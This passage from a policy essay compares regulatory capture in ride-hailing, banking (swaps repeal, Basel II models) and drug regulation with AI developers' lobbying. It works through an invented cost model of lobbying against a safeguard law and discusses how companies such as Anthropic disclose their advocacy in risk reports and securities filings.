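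Protect App-Based Drivers and Services, the campaign for the measure, publicized a much higher figure, an average of $34.46 an hour, from a University of California, Riverside study that counted only active hours and included tips. The choice of hours makes a large difference. Proposition 22 guarantees drivers 120% of the minimum wage, but only from when they accept a request until they complete it. With a minimum wage of $15, that is $18 an hour, so a driver who is on a job for 40 minutes of each hour is guaranteed $12 for that hour, plus an allowance for mileage.

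Jacobs and colleagues concluded that most drivers would be better paid as employees. They compared pay in the same job, so they could not say how many drivers would have lost that job, or the freedom to choose their hours, if the companies had been required to employ them.

The companies have since compromised. In August 2025 they agreed to back a bill that lets drivers form unions, in return for a law that cut the insurance they had to carry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Lyft Drop Opposition to California Driver Union Bill* (2025). Newsom signed the union bill that October. But the president of one drivers' group told CalMatters she was "outraged" by late amendments that would in effect stop her group from representing drivers (*Allow Uber and Lyft drivers to unionize*).

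### The repeal of the swaps rule

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, as when a borrower trades a variable interest rate for a fixed one. Banks also deal in riskier swaps, such as those that pay out if a company defaults. After the 2008 financial crisis, many in Congress did not want banks to make such trades while the government insured their deposits. Section 716 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore required insured banks to move some of their swaps business into separate companies that could not receive federal aid, as MapLight's *House to Vote on Derivatives Bill That Was Written by Citigroup Lobbyists* explains.

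Citigroup had 38 lobbyists working on the financial reform bill, according to the Center for Public Integrity, but Section 716 still became law. In its annual reports over the next few years, Citigroup warned investors that the rule would hurt it more than it hurt competitors that already did this business outside their insured banks. Citigroup therefore had more to gain from repeal than most banks.

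In May 2013 the *New York Times* reported that Citigroup's recommendations accounted for more than 70 of the 85 lines in a House committee's bill to undo most of the rule. The committee approved the bill over the Treasury Department's objections, according to the report, which is quoted in Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR in the News* (2013). Lawmakers copied two important paragraphs almost word for word from a draft by Citigroup and other banks, making two words plural, according to the passage reproduced in Project Syndicate's *Why Let a Bank Write U.S. Financial Reform Legislation*. The public learned of the draft from the *Times*, which had pieced this together from emails.

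The House passed the bill in October 2013, with 70 Democrats voting for it and 119 against. MapLight's *Democrats Voting for Derivatives Bill Receive More Money From Citigroup* (2013) found that the Democrats who voted for it had received, on average, 2.5 times as much money from financial interests as those who voted against it. Donors may have bought some of those votes, but they also tend to give to legislators who already agree with them.

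The Senate never voted on the bill. In December 2014, congressional leaders put nearly the same language into a spending bill that Congress had to pass to keep the government open. Jamie Dimon, who ran JPMorgan Chase, called lawmakers to urge them to vote for it, the *Washington Post* reported. President Obama signed it, and the repeal took effect before most banks had to move anything.

The bank's influence is well documented, because its text can be compared with the bill and the final law. It is much less clear that the public was worse off. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in 2013 that it was not evident the rule made a banking company safer as a whole. Sheila Bair, who led the agency that insures deposits, warned in 2010 that the rule could push risky trades into companies with weaker supervision. Others, including that agency's vice chairman, Thomas Hoenig, wanted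 to keep the rule because it stopped banks from using insured deposits to support their trading.

The case therefore meets most of Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, but not the requirement to show harm to the public interest. But the gains went mainly to the four banks that held more than 90% of the derivatives at American banks, so the repeal did little for the thousands of others.

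### Basel II and banks' own risk models

Banks had influenced a more technical rule a decade earlier. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Banks usually want to hold less capital because that raises the return on each dollar shareholders invest. Under the committee's first agreement, in 1988, a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to an ordinary company, however sound the company was.

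Bankers complained, with some justification, that the first Basel accord required as much capital for a loan to a shaky company as for a loan to a solid one. The Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, pressed the Basel Committee to let banks use their own models. Basel II, published in 2004, allowed large banks to do so if supervisors approved. Each bank estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year and, in the advanced version, how much the bank would lose. A formula then converts the estimates into a capital requirement.

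Small changes in the estimates can change the capital requirement substantially. For example, a bank might have a $100 million loan to a large company, with two and a half years left to run, on which it would lose 45% in a default. If the bank puts the yearly chance of default at 1%, the formula requires about $7.4 million of capital. If it puts the chance at 0.5%, the requirement falls to about $5.6 million. The more optimistic estimate reduces the required capital by $1.8 million, whether or not it is justified.

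American regulators tested the new Basel II rules on 26 banks and reported in 2005 that required capital would fall by 15.5% in total and by 26% at the median bank. This alarmed them enough to delay the rules and add limits. As a result, American banks had not switched to Basel II for their loans when the crisis came in 2008, so the new rules cannot explain those banks' losses.

The better evidence is *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), in which Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig compared loans for which German banks used their own models with loans under the older approach. The models predicted fewer defaults than occurred. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their loan officers knew about risks missing from the regulatory estimates.

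The political scientist Ranjit Lall argued in *From Failure to Failure* (2012) that large international banks captured the process because they had early access to the committee. Smaller banks, which could not afford such models, had to keep using fixed weights. But supervisors also had their own reasons to want a standard that reflected risk better.

Citigroup told investors during the negotiations that it was taking part in efforts to refine the new standards. An attentive reader would have known that the bank had some influence, but not what it was asking for or how much capital it might save. In 2017 the Basel Committee limited how much banks could benefit from using their own models. Once the change is fully in place, a bank that uses its own models must base its capital on risk-weighted assets equal to at least 72.5% of the total under the standard approach.

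### Drug user fees

Drug companies negotiate with their regulator more openly than banks did. In the 1980s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took more than two years to review a new drug, and both the industry and AIDS activists wanted faster decisions. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) let the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA promised to decide most applications by a deadline. For an ordinary new drug, the deadline is now ten months after the FDA accepts the application for review, and for an urgent one it is six.

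The arrangement expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that contains the deadlines and other promises. According to Mondaq's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization*, Congress usually passes a bill to put the agreement into effect, and lawmakers regard the bill as must-pass because the agency would lose crucial funding without it.

Reviews became much faster, but the deadlines may have affected safety. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, the co-editor of the book on regulatory capture, and two medical researchers studied drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline. They found that companies later had to withdraw these drugs for safety reasons, or add the strongest type of warning, more often than with drugs approved at other times. A reviewer with an unanswered question in the ninth month may approve a drug that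 she would have examined further with three more months.

FDA analysts disputed the data behind this finding. Carpenter and other colleagues reported a similar pattern in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). But Ernst Berndt and colleagues found in 2005 that the overall rate of withdrawals did not rise significantly after the fees began. The two results are compatible, because deadlines could cause mistakes in a few rushed cases while extra reviewers prevented mistakes in others.

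Tomas Philipson, Berndt and others later estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that unsafe drugs had cost no more than 56,000 years, even on the extreme assumption that the law was to blame for every drug that companies submitted in its first decade and later withdrew for safety reasons. On these figures, patients gained along with the companies. The estimates do not show that the industry's terms were the best available, because Congress could have used taxes to pay for the extra reviewers and set looser deadlines.

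The latest renewal shows how unequal access can be even when the process is public. *BIO 2026* (Orelli, 2026) reports that industry and the FDA held 127 negotiating sessions. At one in March, staff from Pfizer, Amgen, Vertex and Bayer discussed the wording of the draft letter with officials, according to FDA minutes (2026). Patient and consumer groups had a separate series of meetings, also recorded in FDA minutes. At the sixth, in April, they raised concerns about public health, transparency and researchers' access to data. At the seventh, which lasted half an hour, officials confirmed that the negotiations with industry were over.

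The industry also appears to have changed at least one important term. The FDA had wanted to charge companies $10 million if they first tested a drug in people overseas. By April, negotiators had replaced this with a $2 million fee reduction for companies that ran first-in-human trials in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026).

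The FDA published the proposed letter in August 2026. A new provision would let the agency extend a deadline once at its discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). That could ease the pressure Carpenter was worried about, depending on how often officials use it. Public comments closed in October, and the FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. The current law expires in September 2027.

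Drug companies commonly warn investors that a shortage of money or staff at the FDA could delay their products. The industry helps negotiate the fees that prevent such shortages, though the warnings make them sound like an outside risk. The minutes of those negotiations are public, and the trade group BIO openly calls itself "a lead industry negotiator." Investors who look beyond the annual report can therefore learn far more about this influence than about Citigroup's draft or Uber's early lobbying.

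### Medicare price negotiation

The drug industry won a larger victory in 2003 but eventually lost it. That year Congress added prescription drugs to Medicare, the federal health program mainly for older people, and barred the government from negotiating prices with manufacturers. Companies gained millions of better-insured customers without having to negotiate with their largest buyer. Representative Billy Tauzin, who had helped write the law, became head of the industry's main trade association, PhRMA, just over a year later.

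The drug industry defended the ban on Medicare price negotiation for almost two decades. In 2009 it agreed to contribute about $80 billion over ten years to President Obama's health reforms, partly in return for protection from direct price negotiation. In 2016 drug companies raised more than $100 million to defeat a California measure that would have limited what state programs paid for drugs, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. Meanwhile, drug companies warned investors in their annual reports that Congress might one day let Medicare negotiate.

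Congress did so in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which passed with only Democratic votes. The industry spent more than $350 million on federal lobbying that year, according to the research group OpenSecrets. But high drug prices had become a leading complaint among voters of both parties, and Democrats briefly controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress. The warning in the annual reports proved accurate, and the industry's influence delayed the law but did not prevent it.

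Medicare's first ten negotiated drug prices took effect in January 2026. Fifteen more will follow in 2027 and another fifteen in 2028, according to KFF's *Key Facts About Medicare Drug Price Negotiation*. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, estimates that the second group of prices would have saved $12 billion if they had applied in 2024.

The industry still influenced the details. Moderate Democrats insisted on a narrower plan than the party's leaders first proposed, so most drugs become eligible only after seven or eleven years on the market, depending on the type. In 2025 Congress exempted more drugs for rare diseases, as companies had asked. These concessions fit the finding in studies of lobbying that businesses have more success influencing the content of rules than whether they pass.

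Even if the 2022 law was a defeat for the drug companies, the delay before it was valuable to them. If negotiation would have saved Medicare $5 billion a year from 2006, when the drug benefit began, until the end of 2025, the ban on it was worth $100 billion to the companies. The $5 billion is only an illustration, and budget officials had expected negotiation to save little unless the government could also refuse to pay for a drug or penalize its maker.

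### What carries over to AI

These cases suggest checking whether a developer's filings disclose its lobbying and the wording it has proposed. Uber told investors in its risk factors about a ballot measure it had formally filed, but left out its lobbying. Citigroup mentioned its part in the Basel negotiations only in general terms. Anthropic's prospectus is more open about advocacy than Uber's was, but like Citigroup's disclosures about Basel, it tells investors that the company is trying to influence rules and not what wording it has proposed.

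AI developers do much of the measuring that regulation depends on, as banks did under Basel II. State laws rely heavily on developers' own assessments of how dangerous their models are, and a developer that rates a model as safer may save money on safeguards. The German evidence is a reason to check these assessments even when a company's staff are competent and its methods look rigorous. Legislators could also copy the 2017 reform by setting minimum safeguards that a favorable assessment could not reduce.

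Risk estimates will be harder to check for AI than for loans. A bank makes thousands of loans, so if it predicts that 1% will default and 2% do, supervisors can see the error within a few years. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose developers release 48 advanced models in a year and put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 for each. If they are right, there is about a 95% chance that the year will pass without one. If the true chance is ten times higher, a year without a catastrophe is still more likely than not, at about 62%. Regulators would have to examine the developers' tests, because they could learn little from a good safety record.

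Banking and drug regulators have had decades to build the staff and powers for such examinations. The FDA employs its own reviewers, and a company cannot sell a new drug until they approve it. Drug companies therefore want the agency to have enough people, even if they would prefer it to be lenient. The state laws on AI let a developer release a model without anyone's permission, so a developer has less to lose if the responsible office is short of staff.

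Amodei's proposal that the government be able to block dangerous models would make AI regulation more like drug regulation. If Congress adopted it, the review deadline could become as important as the safety standard. A ten-month review is tolerable for a drug that may sell for more than a decade, but several AI developers now replace their best models within months, so they would have strong reasons to ask for a deadline of weeks. The FDA's experience suggests that such a deadline could affect which models officials approve.

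AI developers may find it harder to repeat Uber's victory. Uber could point to passengers who wanted cheap rides and drivers who wanted flexible hours, and the ballot question affected both directly. Developers have even more users, but most would hardly notice a law on safety frameworks. If a rule took away a popular model, though, a developer could try to mobilize its customers as Uber did.

The swaps repeal is a closer parallel to the fight over federal preemption. Supporters of preemption tried the same tactic in 2025, but they faced prominent opponents in the states. The swaps rule had fewer defenders outside Washington because few voters knew what a swap was. Technical clauses in an AI bill, such as the definition of a covered model, could attract as little attention.

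Relying on later reversals to correct such clauses would be unwise. Congress took 19 years to undo the ban on Medicare negotiation, and voters would probably have to approve any return to employee status for California's drivers. In the meantime, patients could at least see what they paid, and drivers could see what they earned. People affected by a weak AI safety rule might have no comparable sign of a problem until an accident happened.

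## Whether treating rules as fixed leads to worse decisions

Uber, Citigroup and the drug makers all warned investors about rules they were working to change. A forecast that leaves out this work may mislead readers without making the company's own decisions worse. A simple calculation helps show when the omission does harm, and to whom.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer must decide whether to build a safeguard, such as a filter that stops a model from helping people make weapons. Building it now costs $100 million. If the developer waits and a law then requires the safeguard, adding it to finished products costs $180 million. If no law comes, the developer never builds it and pays nothing.

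Suppose building now costs $100 million, while waiting costs $180 million if a law passes and nothing if it doesn't. If the chance of a law is p, waiting costs $180 million × p on average, so a company that only minimizes cost builds now when p is above 100/180, or about 0.56. At a chance of 0.6, waiting costs $108 million on average, so the company builds now.

Now suppose $10 million of lobbying would cut the chance of a law to 0.4. Waiting would then cost $72 million on average, plus the $10 million for lobbying. The table shows the average cost of each combination.

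| | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| No lobbying | $100 million | $108 million |
| Lobbying | $110 million | $82 million |

The company does best if it lobbies against the law and waits to build the safeguard. If its lobbying lowers the chance of a law from 60% to 40%, its planners might tell the board, "The chance of a law is 40%, so we should not build the safeguard yet." Their arithmetic is correct, but the directors would think the company was responding to politics, and would not know to ask whether it should have paid to lower the chance.

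Lobbying costs this company $18 million less than building the safeguard. If going without it exposes other people to $50 million in expected harm, they lose more than the company saves.

A company that treated the law as fixed would never consider lobbying. Given the 60% chance, it would build the safeguard. This would cost its shareholders $18 million more than necessary, but everyone else would get the safeguard. Planners who overlook their company's influence are therefore less of a danger to the public than planners who use it and then leave it out of the plan.

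The company does worst when its departments plan separately. Its engineers may treat the 60% chance of a law as fixed and build the safeguard, while its lobbyists assume the company will wait to build it. The lobbyists therefore value a 20-point cut in the chance of a law at $36 million and spend the $10 million to get it. The company pays $110 million in total, the highest figure in the table.

Leaving lobbying out of the calculation often doesn't change the decision. If the chance of a law starts at 0.9 and lobbying cuts it to 0.7, waiting still costs $126 million, so the company builds anyway. Lobbying affects the decision only if it moves the chance across 0.56. On Kang's estimates, one energy company's lobbying would rarely do that.

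### Ten companies and a trade association

A group of companies can cross the threshold even if none could alone. Suppose ten developers face the same choice, and each can spend $1 million on lobbying to cut the chance of a law by two percentage points. A developer that lobbies alone lowers the chance to 0.58. Waiting then costs it $105.4 million, including the lobbying, so it builds. If all ten lobby, the chance falls to 0.4. Waiting then costs each of them $73 million, so none of them builds.

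A trade association would need only three of the ten companies to start the lobbying campaign. With three lobbying, the chance that the rule passes is 0.54, and waiting costs each of them $98.2 million, slightly less than building. The other seven then have reason to wait and join the lobbying, because each company that joins spends $1 million and lowers the chance by two percentage points, which saves it $3.6 million.

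Each of the ten companies could later truthfully tell investors that its own lobbying had not affected its decision, because without its two-point effect the chance would have been 0.42 and it would still have waited. But their combined lobbying kept all ten from building, and none of these statements would disclose that. A useful disclosure therefore has to cover the associations a company funds as well as its own lobbyists.

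American law also makes joint lobbying easier than the alternatives. Competitors may generally lobby together to defeat a law that would require a safeguard, but they could be breaking antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to postpone the safeguard, even though the delay could be much the same. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it.

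### Advocacy for a rule

Influence can also make a safeguard worth building. If the rule has a 0.5 chance of passing, waiting has an expected cost of $90 million, which is less than the cost of building, so a company that only minimizes cost waits. If advocacy raises the chance to 0.7, the expected cost of waiting rises to $126 million and building becomes cheaper.

Such a company would never pay for the campaign, though, because it would be trading a $90 million plan for one that costs $100 million plus the advocacy. A developer that campaigns for a rule must have some other reason, such as wanting its competitors' models to have the safeguard or expecting the rule to hurt those competitors more.

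A developer with such a reason can still lose money by treating the rule as fixed. Its policy staff may be raising the chance of the rule to 0.7 while its engineers plan for 0.5 and wait to build the safeguard. The company then faces an expected cost of $126 million for a safeguard it could have built for $100 million.

### Decision-dependent uncertainty

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like factories and oil fields, have studied this problem for decades under the name decision-dependent uncertainty. *A Class of stochastic programs with decision dependent uncertainty* (Goel and Grossmann, 2006) pointed out that standard planning under uncertainty assumes that chance events are independent of the planner's decisions. It presented a method for cases where decisions affect when the planner learns something. An oil company, for example, may find out how much oil a field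 holds only by drilling, although drilling doesn't change the amount.

According to *Decision Programming for Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019), most research in this field deals with the timing of information. Lobbying belongs to the less studied kind of problem, in which decisions change the probabilities. Hellemo, Barton and Tomasgard (2018) modeled several versions of this problem in *Decision-dependent probabilities in stochastic programs with recourse*. In one, the decision sets the weight of each of several probability distributions.

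The lobbying example fits that version easily. Let x be the share of the full $10 million campaign that the company pays for, from 0 to 1, and assume that the effect grows in proportion. The chance of a law is then a mixture of the two forecasts:

p = 0.6 × (1 − x) + 0.4 × x = 0.6 − 0.2x

In millions of dollars, waiting costs 180 × (0.6 − 0.2x) + 10x, which simplifies to 108 − 26x, so more lobbying lowers the cost if the company waits. Building costs 100 + 10x, so lobbying only adds to the cost if the company builds. The company therefore needs to choose x and decide whether to build together.

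The kind of uncertainty that Goel and Grossmann studied matters for regulation too. Suppose the company could pay $10 million to learn now whether the law will pass. It would build only if the law was going to pass, so its average cost would be 0.6 × $100 million plus the $10 million, or $70 million. That is cheaper than lobbying, and it doesn't change the law's chance of passing. No company can buy certainty about what Congress will do, but a developer can learn something about what the law will require by asking an agency for early guidance or trying out a proposed requirement on itself.

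Planners also have a reasonable argument for treating rules as fixed. *A class of stochastic programs with decision dependent random elements* (1998) describes planning problems as significantly harder to solve when decisions affect the probabilities. The example has four combinations, but a real developer faces dozens of bills in many places and competitors who also lobby. The developer's estimate of its own effect might be little better than a guess. Still, planners who can't quantify the company's influence can tell the board the direction of that influence.

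### What the example leaves out

A company may build a safeguard for reasons other than cost. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Someone who considered only the cost of complying with a future law would not predict this pause. The pause could also help Anthropic's campaign for common limits, so it is hard to separate the company's concern about safety from its efforts to influence the rules.

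The example also assumes that the law's content is fixed, although studies give better evidence that businesses influence a law's details than that they influence whether it passes. Suppose lobbyists can't change the 60% chance but win an exemption that cuts the later cost from $180 million to $140 million. The expected cost of waiting is then $84 million, plus $10 million for lobbying, so the company doesn't build. A forecast could therefore give the correct odds of a law passing and still leave out the lobbying that determined the company's decision.

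Karnofsky argued that lawmakers find it easier to require a safeguard that a major developer already uses. Building a safeguard early may therefore raise the chance of a law that also binds competitors, while waiting may help keep that chance low. A $10 million lobbying campaign could also backfire if a leaked letter angered legislators and raised the chance of a law to 0.7, because waiting would then be more expensive.

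These omissions make it harder to estimate how often a plan that records only the final probability leads to a different decision, but they don't justify such a plan. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens at AI companies.

### What lobbying registers show

Outsiders who wanted to check the 40% in the example would start with the company's lobbying reports. American reports list the bills lobbyists worked on and the chambers and agencies they contacted, but don't have to include whether the company supported a bill, which clause it wanted to change or which official it met. The company also reports one total for the quarter, so a reader can't tell whether it spent $10 million lobbying on the safeguard bill or on taxes.

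Another gap in the law is that a person counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time they work for the client over a three-month period. This matters for AI because a chief executive who spends two days in Washington persuading senators may well have more effect than the company's registered lobbyists, but will probably not be listed among them. Companies also do not have to attach the texts they hand out, so a report on Anthropic's lobbying could have listed federal AI legislation as a subject without revealing the draft bill that *Politico* published.

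Companies in the European Union's Transparency Register list the EU proposals they try to influence, the associations they belong to, and their yearly spending within a range. European commissioners may meet lobbyists only if they are registered, and must publish those meetings. The register does not cover lobbying of national governments in their own capitals, so it would not have included Mistral's contacts with French ministers during the negotiations over the AI Act. The register's staff can remove a company that gives false information, but they can't fine it.

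An outsider who combined the two systems could learn that a developer was active on a bill and roughly how much it spent on politics, but not what the developer wanted or whether any decision about a safeguard depended on the bill's outcome.

### How energy companies compare lobbying with their goals

Some energy companies publish more than these registers require, mostly because investors pressed them to. In 2019 Shell compared the climate positions of 19 trade associations with its own. It found a serious conflict with one, American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, and decided to leave it. It found smaller conflicts with nine others, including the American Petroleum Institute, but stayed in them.

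Shareholders pushed two American companies to report on whether their lobbying fitted the goals of the Paris climate agreement. A proposal for such a report won 53% of votes at Chevron's 2020 annual meeting, and a similar one won about 64% at ExxonMobil the next year. Both companies had opposed the proposals but later published reports.

These reports address the weakness in the ten-company example because they cover what a company's associations do in its name. They can also lead to action, as they did at Shell. But the company usually chooses the standard, does the comparison and decides which conflicts are serious. InfluenceMap, a research group that tracks corporate lobbying on climate, has repeatedly found that companies' reviews overlook conflicts with associations they belong to.

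A company's stated position can also differ from its real aim. ExxonMobil had long said it supported a carbon tax. In 2021, Greenpeace's investigative unit secretly filmed one of the company's senior lobbyists, who said that such a tax was not going to happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. ExxonMobil's chief executive said the comments did not represent its position. Anyone who compared only official positions would have counted ExxonMobil's support for the tax in its favor.

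An AI developer could do better by comparing its safety recommendations with the changes it requested in each bill. For example, Anthropic recommends in its Responsible Scaling Policy that third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate, but its draft federal bill relied on evaluators that certified themselves. If the company had compared the two clause by clause, it would have had to explain the difference before critics pointed it out.

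### Whether Anthropic has used its reporting clause

The July version of Anthropic's policy requires the company to describe its advocacy in a Risk Report, but only if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. Anthropic still listed that version as current in December 2026. It does not appear to have applied the requirement in either its February or its August Risk Report.

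Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated three of its four priority risks as very low. It rated the fourth, help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, as low but with substantial uncertainty. The company therefore did not need to rely on other developers' conduct, and the report has no section on advocacy efforts.

Anthropic mentioned its policy work in a section on the benefits of being a leading AI company. It wrote that it had supported SB 53 and had provided analysis of "both the pros and cons" of SB 1047. That phrase describes its final letter on SB 1047 fairly well but leaves out an earlier letter in which the company asked for a weaker bill. The section was meant to show the good that Anthropic does, so the company had little reason to include its requests for lighter rules.

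By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, as Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). METR, an outside reviewer, broadly agreed with the company's assessment of another danger, the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

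The clause would not have applied in August either, because the risks were still rated low. The company again listed its policy work among the benefits. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, this work included support for SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and the Massachusetts proposal, and opposition to federal preemption. Two months later, *Politico* published the company's draft bill, which would have displaced many state laws.

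The clause may also be hard to use when it does apply, because Anthropic would first have to announce that AI was imposing a high risk on the world and that it intended to continue. Williams and Freund consider this possible warning a strength of the Risk Reports, because it would alert the public even if development went ahead. But the prospect of alerting the public might make executives at a newly listed company hesitate to conclude that the risk was high. The duty to report advocacy would be more useful if it applied to every Risk Report, whatever the level of risk.

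Anthropic has at least two other places where it could report its influence. One is the yearly *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which has a chapter on making safety a universal practice that the law supports. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, distinguishes outcomes that Anthropic controls directly from those that depend on partners, including governments. The other is a statement like the one Anthropic published about its donation to Public First Action, explaining that it wanted governments to be able to block dangerous models. Both connect the company's political work with the laws it hopes for, but a reader would still need to know which of the company's internal decisions depend on getting those laws.

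### A rewritten risk factor

A securities filing could supply that link. Here is an invented risk factor of the usual kind:

> New laws may require us to add safeguards to our models. Complying with these laws could increase our costs and delay our products.

The company in the worked example could write this instead:

> Congress is considering a bill that would require us to add a safeguard to our models. We and a trade association we help fund oppose the bill, and we spent $10 million this year trying to defeat it. We have postponed building the safeguard, partly because we expect this opposition to make the bill less likely to pass. Building it now would cost about $100 million. If we wait and the bill passes, we expect to spend about $180 million.

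Investors can learn from the second version that the company is betting on its own lobbying and how much it stands to lose. Other readers can see that the company has postponed the safeguard partly because of that bet. The second version gives no probability because any figure would be a guess that investors might mistake for a measurement.

Lawyers would object that the new passage creates more ways to be sued. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can use the SEC's main antifraud rule to sue over a statement that an omission makes misleading, but not over pure silence. A company that describes its opposition to one bill and forgets to mention another may face more legal risk than one that mentions neither. The protection for forecasts would not help much, because most of the passage concerns what the company has already done.

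This objection is serious, but careful drafting can limit the problem. The company could say that it is describing only its largest efforts and give the rest in a separate, regularly updated report. It already has to keep records of its federal lobbying. The original passage also carries legal risk, since a court might consider it misleading to present a cost as something that may simply happen when the company has made a large bet against it.

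The SEC is unlikely to require such passages soon. Since 2015 Congress has repeatedly used spending laws to stop the agency from finishing a rule on disclosing political contributions and payments to trade associations. Companies might also argue in court that being required to describe their lobbying in a particular way violates their freedom of speech.

Publishing a developer's requests to legislators could make compromise harder. A developer might privately accept an audit requirement in return for a longer deadline, but refuse if its first offer had to be public. Legislators might resent a filing that made them look easy to influence, and hostile officials would have a list of the company's positions. Publishing requests after a committee has voted would protect most negotiations, but it would give the public less chance to respond. Confidentiality protects little once legislators have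 written a request into a public draft.

Competitors would also learn from the rewritten passage what the safeguard costs and that the company doesn't have it. This would interest people who want to misuse the model, too. A company could reduce both problems by giving a range of costs and describing the safeguard only in general terms, as long as investors could still see how much the company is risking.

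The first company to publish such a passage would look worse than competitors that lobby just as much but keep quiet. Each developer may therefore prefer to say nothing, even if all of them would accept a common standard. Shareholders at Chevron and ExxonMobil solved a similar problem by voting for disclosure, but this is harder to do at AI companies. OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, and the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold enough votes to defeat any shareholder proposal.
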